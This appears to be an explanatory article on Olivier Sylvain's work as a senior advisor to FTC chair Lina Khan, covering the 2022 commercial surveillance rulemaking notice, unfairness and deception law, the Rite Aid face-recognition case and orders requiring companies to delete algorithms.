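# Olivier Sylvain at the Federal Trade Commission under Lina Khan: data rules and AI enforcement

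## What was Olivier Sylvain's job at the FTC, and what could the agency do?

Olivier Sylvain, an American legal scholar and professor at Fordham University in New York, was a senior advisor to Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), from 2021 to 2023. The FTC enforces US antitrust law and, across most of the economy, consumer protection law. Congress has never given it a general privacy statute or one for artificial intelligence. Under Khan, the agency tried to address both areas through a much older ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In 2022 it asked the public whether it should write rules on commercial surveillance, its term for the business of collecting consumer data and making money from it. It also brought cases over AI products, and some of those cases ended with orders to delete algorithms. Sylvain worked close to this effort, but his influence on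 it is hard to measure because an agency's formal decisions show little of what its advisors contributed.

### The appointment

Sylvain's best-known work before he joined the FTC was on Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for content that other people supply. The FTC does not administer that law. He testified about it to the Senate Commerce Committee on July 28, 2020, at a hearing on a reform bill called the PACT Act, according to Fordham Law School's *Professor Olivier Sylvain at Senate Commerce Committee* (2020). His other work was closer to the agency's. He taught privacy and data protection law, as well as administrative law, which governs how agencies make rules and decide cases, and he had written about the social effects of AI. Before his academic career, he litigated at the firm Jenner & Block and held a fellowship in the national legal office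 of the American Civil Liberties Union. He was board president of the ACLU's New York affiliate until September 2021.

Khan appointed Sylvain on October 7, 2021, according to the law firm Hunton. His university's law school, Fordham, was the first to announce the news, saying he would advise on "rulemaking and emerging tech, among other issues". In a statement Fordham published, Sylvain said he looked forward to working on "some of the most vexing problems in our networked information economy" and had never imagined working in a federal agency. CDIA, a trade association for companies that deal in consumer data, noted that the FTC itself had not announced the hire, and saw it as a further sign that Khan intended to scrutinize technology, including AI.

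The FTC announced Sylvain's appointment in November 2021, after Fordham had. The announcement probably came on November 19, since the news site ExecutiveGov said it was made on a Friday and PYMNTS's *FTC Announces New Appointments In Leadership Positions* (2021) is dated Sunday, November 21. The FTC called Sylvain "Senior Advisor on Technology to the Chair" and did not mention rulemaking. Rulemaking was part of the job from the start, and the FTC probably left it out because it was giving a title, whereas Fordham had listed his tasks.

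The FTC placed him in an "informal AI Strategy Group" inside its Office of Policy Planning, where he and three colleagues would work with the agency's chief technology officer and technologists and advise policy staff on emerging technology. The other three all came from the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University that studies the social consequences of AI, and all three had the title of senior advisor on artificial intelligence:

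- Meredith Whittaker, the institute's faculty director, had founded Google's Open Research Group and worked on the political economy of AI.
- Amba Kak, its director of global policy, had studied algorithmic accountability and the regulation of biometrics, and had earlier worked on policy at Mozilla.
- Sarah Myers West, a research scholar there, worked on technology, labour and the accountability of platforms.

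Khan gave the same reason for these hires and for hiring the economist John Kwoka, who came to work on mergers. She wanted to be sure that the agency's "law enforcement and policy work are keeping pace with new market realities". She gave no separate reason for choosing Sylvain, but his record suggests one. He was the member of the group who taught the law of agency procedure, and an agency considering new rules needs someone who knows how courts strike rules down.

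Within a year he had been temporarily posted to the Bureau of Consumer Protection, the FTC division that investigates unfair and deceptive practices and brings the cases. He moderated a panel of industry representatives at a public forum on September 8, 2022, where he introduced himself as a senior advisor to the chair "on detail at the Bureau of Consumer Protection", according to the transcript in the FTC's *Commercial Surveillance and Data Security Rulemaking* (2022).

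Sylvain was on leave from Fordham throughout his time at the FTC. Biographical notes from the Knight First Amendment Institute (*Olivier Sylvain*) and Just Security (*Olivier Sylvain*) date his service from 2021 to 2023, but neither gives the month he left. His next post was a fellowship at the Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, from 2024 to 2026, according to the institute's *Visiting Scholars and Affiliates*.

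### What an advisor can decide

As an advisor to the chair, Sylvain had no formal power of his own. The U.S. Congress' *Federal Trade Commission Act* (1914) gives the agency's powers to five commissioners, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. No more than three may belong to one party. Only the Commission can issue a complaint, the document that opens a case. It must first have reason to believe that a company is breaking or has broken the law, and must also think that a proceeding would serve the public. Staff lawyers from the bureaus or the regional offices then prosecute the case, according to the FTC's (2025) overview of its authority. An advisor can't vote on a complaint or prosecute a case on his own authority. He can draft, argue, suggest questions and try to persuade the chair, who has one vote like every other commissioner.

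The two Republican commissioners dissented from many decisions, and Khan's majority went ahead anyway, according to the law firm BCLP's *A Noisy Exit by FTC Commissioner Wilson* (2023). When she resigned, Christine Wilson, one of the two, accused Khan of having "consolidated power within the Office of the Chairman" and undermined the commission structure. If Wilson was right, advisors such as Sylvain may have had more influence than the organisation chart suggests. This is weak evidence, because Wilson was an opponent explaining her departure and she accused Khan rather than any advisor.

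A complaint, settlement or notice from these years is good evidence of what a majority of commissioners would vote for, but not of what Sylvain thought. He may have written parts of a document or lost an argument about it, and an advisor does not publish a dissent as a commissioner can. Evidence of his own views has to come from what he said or wrote under his own name.

### Deception and unfairness

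Khan's FTC relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The wording is deliberately broad. In a 1980 letter to two senators explaining how it interpreted "unfair", the FTC recalled that Congress had thought any list of unfair practices would soon go out of date or leave loopholes. Congress therefore left the Commission to identify such practices and the courts to review its decisions. This breadth is why the law can apply to phone apps, which it long predates, and also why companies complain that they cannot tell in advance what it forbids. The Commission conceded in the same letter that the uncertainty had been "honestly troublesome" for some businesses.

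Deception is the simpler of the two tests. The FTC (1983) set it out in a policy statement, over the dissents of two commissioners. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. The agency need not prove that anyone was actually misled. A company is not liable for every unreasonable misreading, such as a few people's belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, an example the FTC took from an older decision. Fine print may not correct a misleading headline, because reasonable people often read only the headline.

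Unfairness requires no lie. The Commission must show three things about the practice:

1. It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The 1980 letter explains these terms, and Congress later wrote the test into the Act. Substantial injury usually means lost money, though unwarranted risks to health or safety can also count. Offence and emotional upset ordinarily do not. A small harm to many people can be enough, as can a significant risk of concrete harm. The second condition assumes that people can normally shop around and refuse a bad offer, so the Commission looks for seller conduct that interferes with free choice. For the third, it weighs the practice's benefits, such as a lower price, and the burdens of the remedy, including paperwork and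 weaker incentives to innovate.

The tests can give different results. In a hypothetical case, a free weather app asks for the user's location "to show the forecast where you are". It does show the forecast, but it also sells a record of each phone's movements to a data broker and mentions this only deep in its privacy policy.

The deception case is fairly direct. The request gives one purpose and omits another, and a reasonable person would probably assume the stated purpose was the only one. The omission is material because many people would refuse if they knew about the broker. The app's best defence is the sentence in the privacy policy, but it isn't a very good defence if hardly any reasonable user would come across that sentence.

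Suppose the company changes the screen to say plainly, in large type, that it sells location data. The deception case then fails. An unfairness case may survive, but the FTC has more to prove. It would have to show an injury, perhaps that a buyer could follow a particular phone from a home to a medical clinic or a domestic violence shelter, which exposes its owner to stalking or the loss of a job. The company would answer that users can avoid the injury by typing in a postcode or choosing another app. That depends on whether the app runs without location access, whether its rivals sell the same data, and whether users could have any idea what the broker's customers do with it. The injury must also be weighed against the benefit of a free service, which the sales pay for. The FTC would want evidence that ordinary advertising could pay for the service too, or that the harm is bad enough to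 outweigh that benefit.

Much of the argument over data and AI concerns cases like the second version of the example. Under the approach that privacy lawyers call notice and choice, a practice is acceptable if the company discloses it and the consumer agrees. The deception test fits that approach well, since it mostly punishes companies whose disclosures are false or incomplete. The unfairness test lets the agency object to a practice even if the company has disclosed it.

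### One company or a whole market

Once the Commission settles on a legal theory, it can bring a case against the weather app alone or write a rule for every company that does the same thing.

A case against the app starts with a complaint. If the company settles, it usually signs a consent order, accepting binding obligations without admitting liability. The public then has thirty days to comment before the Commission decides whether to make the order final. If the company contests the complaint within the agency, an administrative law judge hears the evidence and issues a first decision. Either side can appeal that decision to the full Commission, and the company can then appeal to a federal court of appeals. The resulting order binds only this company, which owes civil penalties for any later violation.

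The companies behind other apps can learn from the case, but it doesn't bind them. However, when the Commission has fully litigated a case before the agency and found a practice unfair or deceptive, it can seek penalties from other companies that knew of the finding and continued the practice. It usually proves they knew by showing that it sent them a copy or synopsis of the finding. Settlements do not count for this purpose, and the lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel of Debevoise & Plimpton observe that the vast majority of FTC cases settle.

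A rule applies to everyone at once. Since 1975 the Commission has had to use Section 18 of the FTC Act to make rules against unfair or deceptive practices. This procedure, called Magnuson-Moss rulemaking, is slower than ordinary agency rulemaking. The Commission must define the forbidden practice "with specificity", must have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent before it proposes a rule, and must offer informal hearings with limited rights of cross-examination. But a company that breaks the finished rule can owe civil penalties for its first offence if it knew or should have known that the rule forbade what it did. It can also owe compensation to injured consumers whether or not it knew. At the 2022 forum, Khan asked whether bad data practices had become so common that the agency should move beyond case-by-case action to "market wide rules".

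### The money after *AMG*

Less than six months before Sylvain's appointment, the Supreme Court had made the case-by-case route much less threatening to companies. The FTC had accused Scott Tucker's payday lending businesses of deceiving borrowers. It skipped its own administrative process and sued in federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a judge for an injunction. The judge ordered Tucker to pay $1.27 billion in restitution and disgorgement (money returned to victims and profits surrendered). On April 22, 2021, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. According to the syllabus in Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the justices held that a "permanent injunction" concerns future conduct and does not allow a court to award money for past conduct. Justice Stephen Breyer's opinion reasoned that Section 19 of the Act already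 provided for money under certain conditions, and that Congress was unlikely to have written those conditions if the FTC could avoid them by using Section 13(b).

For decades, many federal appeals courts had accepted that reading, and Section 13(b) had become the FTC's main way of getting money for first-time violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). The remaining route is longer because the agency must first win a final order in its own administrative process, then bring a second case in federal court under Section 19 and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

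This last condition can be hard to meet in data cases. If the weather app hid its sales to the broker, a court might well call that dishonest. If the app disclosed them in large type, the FTC might still prove the sales unfair and stop them, but it would struggle to show fraud, and the company would probably keep the money it had earned from them.

The ruling did not affect penalties for breaking an existing order or a Section 18 rule, or penalties under certain other statutes such as the children's privacy law. So a rule on data practices became more useful to the FTC after April 2021, as it would restore a financial threat against first offenders. That may be part of why Khan wanted an advisor on rulemaking, but this is an inference. Neither Fordham nor the FTC mentioned the case when they announced the appointment, and Khan's stated reason for considering rules in 2022 was how widespread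 the practices had become.

The FTC also kept its power to seek remedies other than money. Gesser and colleagues linked the *AMG* decision to the agency's growing interest in orders that make a company destroy models built with data it had no right to use. Such a model may have taken years and millions of dollars to develop, and the company would also have to destroy any other models that use its results.

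## What did the 2022 commercial surveillance notice ask, and what became of it?

On August 11, 2022, the Commission voted 3–2 to issue an advance notice of proposed rulemaking (ANPR) on a possible rule for the whole data market. An ANPR is an agency's first request for public comment, made before it drafts a rule. The three Democrats, Khan, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, voted in favour, and the two Republicans, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, dissented. A finished rule would have been the first wholly new one under Section 18 in decades, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022).

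### The 95 questions

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022) defines commercial surveillance as the "collection, aggregation, analysis, retention, transfer, or monetization of consumer data" and its direct derivatives. This covers what people knowingly type into a form and what a company collects while they browse or open an app. Workers and businesses count as consumers. The weather app described earlier would fall under the definition even if it never sold anyone's location, and so would a shop that keeps a list of its customers' past orders. Phillips complained that the term covered any collection or use of consumer data and called it an "academic pejorative". He was right about the breadth, but the definition did not make anything unlawful. The Commission would still have had to show that a particular practice was unfair or deceptive.

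Twelve of the 95 questions dealt with automated decisions. The Commission asked how common algorithmic error is, whether it is inevitable and, if so, what the costs and benefits are of letting companies use automated systems to make decisions about housing, credit and employment. It also asked whether companies trust the outputs too much, whether a rule should require them to certify that their systems are accurate, and who should set the standard.

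Another eight questions concerned discrimination. A lender's model can treat racial groups differently without using race, for example if it considers where applicants studied and scores graduates of historically Black colleges lower as a result. The Commission therefore asked whether it should restrict any system with discriminatory results, whatever data the system used. It also asked about groups that current law does not protect, such as homeless people, and whether its unfairness power allowed it to write antidiscrimination rules.

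The Commission was already skeptical of consent. Its introduction said that, given the scale of the practices, "individual consumer consent may be irrelevant", and it then asked which practices it should prohibit even if consumers agree to them. One alternative was data minimisation, which means collecting only the data a service needs and deleting it when the need ends. Another was purpose limitation, which means using data only for the purpose for which it was collected. The weather app could then use a location for the forecast but could not sell it, even if it disclosed the sale prominently. The Commission also asked whether such limits would hamper machine learning, whether it could enforce them, and whether consumers would have to start paying for services that are now free.

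The questions on young people were mostly about a gap in the children's privacy law, which covers only children under 13. The Commission asked whether teenagers should be able to have their data erased, and whether a rule should restrict personalised advertising to minors even if their parents consent. It also asked whether autoplay and endless scrolling become unfair when a company uses them on minors despite research linking these features to depression or eating disorders. Near the end, it asked whether a rule should include algorithmic disgorgement, an order to delete models built from unlawfully obtained data, among its remedies.

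### From questions to a rule

Magnuson-Moss rulemaking, the Section 18 procedure, has five main steps:

1. The Commission publishes an ANPR describing the area of inquiry, its objective and the possible alternatives, and takes comments.
2. It reviews the comments and decides whether it has reason to believe that particular unfair or deceptive practices are prevalent.
3. If it does, it can publish a notice of proposed rulemaking with the text of a rule and its reasons, and take comments again.
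4. It holds an informal hearing if commenters ask for one, where people can speak and contest disputed facts.
5. It issues the final rule.

Khan's FTC took another rule through all of these steps. It published an ANPR on hidden fees on November 8, 2022, eleven weeks after the surveillance notice appeared in the Federal Register. According to the FTC's *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2025), the proposed rule followed a year later, seventeen commenters took part in a hearing in April 2024, and the final rule came out on January 10, 2025. The procedure took 26 months, which was slow but manageable. The final rule covered only live-event tickets and short-term lodging.

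The Commission can show prevalence by pointing to its own past orders against a practice, or to any other information that indicates a widespread pattern. The surveillance notice listed many past cases, including ones about stalking software, inaccurate tenant screening and a site that published intimate pictures and charged people to remove them. Phillips objected that these were very different businesses, and that the FTC had never brought a case alleging that targeted advertising was itself unfair. His objection was fair for a rule against targeting, but much less so for a rule against secret tracking, on which the agency had brought several cases. For practices it had no orders against, the agency needed outside evidence, which is partly why it wanted the public's comments.

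Slaughter called civil penalties for a first violation, which a Section 18 rule would allow, "a particular necessity" after the *AMG* decision. The Commission also pointed to cases in which an injunction comes too late. After a hacker has taken customers' records, an order can make the company improve its security but cannot undo the theft.

### Sylvain's part in the notice

The Commission named James Trilling, Peder Magee and Sylvain as the staff members the public could contact about the notice. In a footnote to her statement, Slaughter thanked twelve people, listing Sylvain first and the other two contacts last. The list is not alphabetical, so the order may mean something, but she did not explain it.

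Neither document shows which questions he wrote. The Commission asked whether Section 230 would bar rules on automated systems that personalise services or target advertisements. That question is in his own field, but this doesn't show that he wrote it, because any lawyer planning such a rule would have needed an answer.

His recorded remarks come from the public forum of September 8, 2022, where he moderated the industry panel. The FTC had invited Jason Kint of the publishers' association Digital Content Next, Marshall Erwin of the browser maker Mozilla, Paul Martino of the National Retail Federation, and Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI. Finlay said at the start that her organisation, a nonprofit with about 100 partners, was not an industry group. Nobody on the panel represented a data broker or a large advertising platform, though these were among the companies with the most to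 lose from a rule.

Sylvain first asked about best practices, putting aside for the moment how to measure harm. Finlay recommended documenting an AI system at every stage from design to deployment, so that outsiders could audit it. Erwin listed basic security measures such as encryption and multifactor authentication. When Sylvain raised data retention, Erwin said that minimising data was probably among the most fundamental things Mozilla did to protect its users. Kint favoured the global privacy control, a browser setting that tells every site not to track the user. Martino worried that this general signal might override a customer's more specific choices, such as joining a loyalty programme.

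The second question was what the FTC could do to encourage better conduct without making rules. Martino suggested more workshops and reports. If the agency did write a rule, he wanted the agency to warn companies and give them time to fix a problem before taking action. Finlay recommended public consultation and pointed to Britain's code for online services that children are likely to use.

Sylvain then turned to rules that would clarify what the FTC Act forbids. "Harms persist," he said, despite the industry's efforts, and he suggested data security, algorithmic discrimination, children's privacy and workers as possible subjects. He also saw a tension between Martino's principle that the customer is always right and Erwin's point that customers cannot see what companies do with their data. Kint wanted limits on tracking by companies that users have not chosen to deal with, and stricter limits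 for dominant firms. Otherwise, he said, advertisers would move wherever they could still target people. Erwin said bad behaviour online had no consequences. Sylvain asked whether he meant penalties or obligations that make a practice expensive, and Erwin said penalties. Erwin also wanted large platforms to have duties whenever they have good reason to think children are using them. Martino replied that retailers already face consequences for their mistakes, since a data breach drives customers away.

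The last and hardest question was how the Commission should assess the cost of a service that is free because of targeted advertising, when other business models might also keep it free. Sylvain said the notice made the point that companies had an incentive to "hoover up and monetize consumer data". He accepted that this did not always cause harm and that consumers got clear benefits, but said it could increase the risk of harm.

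Nobody gave him a method. Finlay said the rule was outside her organisation's focus, but added that checking a system for discrimination may require more data about race or sex, which creates its own privacy risks. Kint and Martino wanted the FTC to distinguish data that a site uses for its own service from data that third parties collect. Erwin thought advertising based on a site's own data, or on the page a person is reading, could pay for most of the web. Kint came closest to giving a number when he cited, in his opening remarks, research by the economist Alessandro Acquisti that behavioural advertising raises publishers' revenue by only three percent. If that is right, much of the free web might survive without behavioural advertising. But the figure covers only publishers, not the platforms, and Kint's members compete with those platforms for advertising.

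The exchange is useful evidence of what Sylvain thought the agency needed to find out, but weaker evidence of what he wanted it to do, because he was moderating on its behalf and endorsed none of the proposals. His colleague Rashida Richardson moderated the consumer panel that followed, where Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked outright for a data minimisation rule.

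### The dissents and the replies

Phillips thought Congress should decide these matters, and he accused the majority of turning the FTC into a legislature. The US Chamber of Commerce had made a similar case in 2021. Six weeks before the vote, the Supreme Court had applied the major questions doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA*. Under that doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it uses certain powers of great consequence.

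Slaughter answered that in 1975 Congress had expressly told the FTC to define unfair and deceptive practices by rule. She said a rule could reach only conduct that the agency could already have challenged in an individual case, so "we cannot invent the law here". She also argued that the size of an industry didn't matter, since the FTC's rule on franchises already covered a sector with more than 8 million workers. She had the stronger argument on whether the agency may make rules at all. It is much less clear that a court would have called a fully disclosed practice such as targeted advertising unfair, and no rule ever tested that question.

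The commissioners had the same disagreement over the questions on discrimination. Phillips pointed out that the FTC Act never mentions discrimination, lists no protected groups and does not specify whether unequal results are enough without intent. He warned that showing concert advertisements mostly to music lovers could become illegal. This example isn't very convincing, because unfairness requires substantial injury, and missing a concert advertisement hardly causes one. His point about the Act's text is stronger. Slaughter answered that discrimination based on a person's immutable characteristics can meet all three parts of the unfairness test.

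He also objected that 95 questions on so many subjects gave companies no idea what rule was coming. He would have preferred to ask about a specific topic, such as the data that exercise apps collect. He would have supported a rule on data security, where the FTC had brought about 80 cases in twenty years, but only six questions concerned it. Bedoya replied that the Commission was "just asking questions" and that breadth was an advantage at this stage. Khan said the aim was to learn whether a rule was worthwhile and what form it should take.

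Phillips warned that limits on data could reduce competition and raise prices, since data pays for many free services. At the forum, Martino asked the FTC not to burden shops because of risks from companies their customers had never heard of. Khan argued that a rule would make companies' duties clearer and remove lawbreakers' advantage over careful competitors. Neither side could estimate the size of these effects without a draft rule.

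Wilson objected mainly to the timing. She had been willing to consider a privacy rule while Congress did nothing, but by August 2022 the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan bill, was headed for a House vote. She feared that the bill's opponents would use the FTC's notice as an excuse to stop it. Khan promised to reconsider the rulemaking if the bill passed, and Bedoya said he would not vote for any rule that overlapped with it. Slaughter thought it would be worse if the FTC never started and Congress never passed a law. The FTC started the process, but neither it nor Congress produced general privacy rules.

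### A shift from privacy to corporate power?

In *From Privacy to the Data Economy* (2026), the legal scholar María Angel argues that the FTC was attempting more than another privacy rule. She studied 112 FTC documents from May 2018 to January 2025 and considers it significant that the notice's title omits the word "privacy". In her reading, the agency was moving away from individual privacy and consent towards the harms of the data economy as a whole, the power relations within it, and limits on what companies may do.

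One missing word would be weak evidence by itself, but the notice's questions fit Angel's reading fairly well. The Commission counted workers and small businesses as consumers, and it asked whether companies that provide services such as search or social media should be allowed to own businesses that engage in targeted advertising. Angel admires the shift and Phillips disliked the notice, but he too said that it left out privacy. However, the notice also covered data minimisation and consent, which are old subjects in privacy law, so the break was not complete.

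Angel traces the change to Slaughter's work from 2019 and disputes that it began under President Biden. Slaughter's own statement supports this, citing a September 2019 speech in which she called for a Section 18 rule on data. As acting chair, she set up a rulemaking group in March 2021, and the Commission revised its Section 18 procedures that July. Sylvain arrived that October, so he probably did not originate the plan, though he may well have shaped the notice.

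### No proposed rule

The FTC had posted 62 comments by the day of the forum, two and a half weeks after publication, and later moved the comment deadline from October 21 into November. EPIC's *FTC Rulemaking on Commercial Surveillance & Data Security* lists the Partnership on AI, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties among the commenters.

While Khan was chair, The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the agency was privately working on proposed rules that would probably cover algorithmic accountability, among other things. The agency had not published a proposal when the administration changed in January 2025, and Khan's FTC never explained why. The fees rule suggests that the procedure alone did not prevent a proposal. The breadth of the notice is a more likely cause, because the agency would have needed evidence that each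 practice it wanted to restrict was prevalent. A rule on data security alone would have been easier to finish and might have won Phillips's vote. Sylvain left in 2023, so he had no part in decisions made in Khan's final year.

In March 2025, when Andrew Ferguson was the FTC's new chairman, Privacy Daily's *FTC Moving Forward With Trump-Compliant COPPA Rule* (2025) carried the heading "Broad Privacy Rule Shelved". In September 2025 the FTC still listed a "potential" commercial surveillance rule among its current rulemakings likely to affect small businesses. The corresponding list in the FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* of August 14, 2026 omits the rule without explanation, although it keeps a proposed rule on earnings claims that also dates from Khan's time. This printed list is only part of the government's full agenda, so the omission does not amount to a formal withdrawal. Angel is probably right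 that the proceeding "appears to be defunct".

The FTC's current leadership has little enthusiasm for rules of this kind. The agency's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) criticizes "overactive rulemaking" under the previous administration and says Congress created the FTC to enforce the law, "not to make the rules", though it also acknowledges that the FTC has the power to make them. On January 27, 2026, Chris Mufarrige, the director of the Bureau of Consumer Protection, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among the rules it was planning, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids’ Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026).

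He did say that other rules might come. By April the agency was working on an ANPR about fee transparency in online deliveries and groceries, as part of its work on personalised pricing, according to *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026), an analysis of Ferguson's Senate testimony. This project is far smaller than the one Khan began.

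## How has the FTC applied existing law to AI and ordered algorithms deleted?

Without a rule on commercial surveillance, Khan's FTC made its AI policy through individual cases under existing laws. The legal argument was that Section 5 makes no exception for software.

### "No AI exemption"

In April 2023 Khan set out this position together with the heads of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. She said in the CFPB's press release (2023) that "there is no AI exemption." Chopra, Clarke and colleagues wrote in *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices". They defined such systems broadly as software that automates work or helps people make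 decisions, including software not marketed as AI.

In their statement, the four officials mostly repeated warnings their agencies had already given. The CFPB had told lenders that they could not excuse a breach of credit law by saying their technology was too complex or new to explain. The FTC had warned companies against using automated tools with discriminatory effects, making claims about AI without evidence, and releasing AI before assessing its risks. It had also made firms destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected. According to a note at the end, the statement created no new rights and nobody could enforce it.

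The statement was hardly controversial as law, because a company that lies about its product is deceiving people whether or not the product uses AI. But it left open when a company's honest but careless use of AI becomes unfair. The FTC gave its fullest answer eight months later.

### Rite Aid

On December 19, 2023, the Commission sued the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of face recognition and announced a settlement the same day. The vote was 3–0, but both Republican seats were vacant, so the vote is not evidence of bipartisan support.

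Rite Aid had used the technology in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. According to the complaint by the FTC (2023), the system worked like this:

1. Rite Aid and its two software vendors built a database of at least tens of thousands of "persons of interest". Many of the pictures were poor stills from security cameras, and the company generally kept them indefinitely.
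2. Cameras photographed everyone who entered or walked through a store, and the software compared each face with the database.
3. The software gave each comparison a score for how confident it was that the two faces matched. If the score passed a threshold, employees got an alert on their phones, usually without the score.
4. The alert included an instruction. For most people in the database, employees were to approach them, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

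The system made thousands of false matches. One picture set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores from New York to Los Angeles. Employees in the Bronx added another picture that produced over 1,000 alerts in about two months, more than 99 percent of them in or near Los Angeles. Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it, and its first vendor had disclaimed in the contract any responsibility for misidentification. Employees were supposed to record the outcome of every alert but skipped about two thirds. An internal presentation arguing for expanding the programme listed a single risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

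The errors probably did not affect all racial groups equally. About 80 percent of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with face recognition were in areas where white people were not the largest group. Alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas were also more likely to have low confidence scores. In one case, employees called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her to a picture they described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

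To call all this unfair, the FTC had to meet the three conditions of the unfairness test, and it spent most of its effort on the first, substantial injury. Employees followed customers, searched them, accused them of theft in front of their families and ordered them out before they could buy medicine. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, whose mother missed work because the child was so upset. Humiliation alone would have been a weak basis for the case, since the FTC's 1980 policy ordinarily excludes emotional harm. The searches, the missed medicines and the risk of wrongful arrest fit the policy much better.

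On the second condition, the FTC asserted without much argument that customers could not reasonably avoid the injury, but the facts it presented support this. Rite Aid did not tell customers what the cameras were for and instructed employees not to reveal it. Even a customer who knew their purpose could not have found out that the software would mistake her for someone else.

The FTC dealt with the third condition, the balance of harms and benefits, in one sentence. It did not estimate how much theft the system had prevented or whether this had kept prices down. Rite Aid would surely have raised both points in a trial. However, the FTC objected that Rite Aid had used face recognition "without taking reasonable steps" to prevent harm, not that using it in shops was unfair in itself, and it is hard to see what customers gained from the lack of testing and training. This careful framing makes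 the precedent narrower than it first appears. A shop that tests its system, trains its staff and corrects errors could argue that the Rite Aid case has little relevance to its own.

The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. According to the FTC's announcement, the company also had to:

- delete the photos it had collected through the system and any algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same;
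- notify people when it added their biometric data to a database of this kind or took action against them because of a match;
- investigate complaints and answer them in writing;
- stop using any similar system if it could not control the risks.

The FTC also accused Rite Aid of breaking a 2010 data security order but did not ask for a fine, possibly because the company was bankrupt at the time. A federal court entered the new order in February 2024. No judge examined the allegations, so the case shows how the FTC read the unfairness test, but not whether a court would agree.

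In September 2022, Sylvain was working in the Bureau of Consumer Protection, which later brought the case. He was not among the five bureau lawyers the FTC named as the principal attorneys on the case, and he may have left by the time it sued.

### Why delete a model?

The order to delete algorithms was the most unusual part of the settlement, though the FTC had used it since 2019. FTC officials called the remedy algorithmic disgorgement, and many lawyers now call it model deletion.

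A computer trains a machine learning model by working through a set of data and adjusting many numerical weights until the model makes fewer errors. The weights hold what the model has learned, so it keeps working after its owner erases the data. Suppose the data broker that bought location records from the weather app trains a model on them to predict which households are likely to need medical care. If the FTC orders only the records deleted, the broker can still sell the model's predictions, including predictions about people who never used the app.

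Some of the data may also survive in a trained model after the raw data is deleted. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) cites Google researchers who got ChatGPT to reproduce more than 10,000 passages of its training data word for word. An existing model can also help its owner train the next one. A company that expects to lose only the raw data therefore has little reason to obey the law.

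*Algorithms and Economic Justice* (Slaughter, Kopec and Batal, 2021) defended the remedy on the principle that a company should not profit from data it collected illegally or from an algorithm it built with it. Slaughter thought the FTC could already order deletion under its general power to fit a remedy to the violation.

The remedy became more useful after the Supreme Court's *AMG* decision made it harder for the FTC to recover money. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, argues that the FTC can still order deletion after that ruling because deletion takes no money and only prevents future use of the model. If he is right, "disgorgement" was an unfortunate name for the FTC to choose, because it suggests the kind of remedy the Court ruled out.

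In a September 2025 review for the online journal Jotwell, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski suggests that Slaughter and her fellow commissioner Rohit Chopra may have been building a replacement for the powers the FTC was losing. The dates only partly support this, since the first deletion order came 17 months before *AMG* and the second settlement was public by January 2021. In some later cases, the FTC could still collect civil penalties under the children's privacy law. The decision probably better explains why the FTC kept using the remedy than why the FTC invented it.

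### The cases

Chopra had asked for a similar remedy before the FTC first used it. In September 2019 Google agreed to pay a fine for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent. Chopra dissented, partly because Google would keep a predictive algorithm that the data had made more valuable. Two months later the Commission ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from tens of millions of Facebook users, to delete any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from that data. The later orders use similar wording.

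| Company | Date of order | What the FTC alleged | Was Sylvain at the FTC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | November 2019 | Told Facebook users it would not collect identifying data, then did | No |
| Everalbum | May 2021 | Misled users of a photo app about face recognition and kept photos from deactivated accounts | No |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and Kurbo | March 2022 | Collected children's data illegally through a weight-loss app | Yes |
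| Ring | June 2023 | Mishandled recordings from customers' home cameras | Unclear |
| Edmodo | June 2023 | Broke the children's privacy law on an education platform | Unclear |
| Rite Aid | February 2024 | Used face recognition unfairly | No, but unclear for the December 2023 complaint |

Only the WW order falls clearly within Sylvain's time at the agency, because the month he left in 2023 is not public. Its deletion clause is nearly identical to the one in the Everalbum order, which the Commission made final five months before Khan appointed him. He therefore did not invent the remedy, though he may have contributed to its later use.

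Some orders were stricter than others. Ring had to delete its affected models "unless such deletion is technically infeasible", which is a large exception if engineers cannot easily separate one model from another. In the same year, the FTC accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant and using them to train speech recognition. Amazon could keep the models it had already trained and only had to stop using recordings to build or improve models once the law required it to delete those recordings. The seriousness of the conduct does not easily explain the difference. The FTC may have thought that destroying Alexa's speech models would be excessive, or Amazon may have negotiated well.

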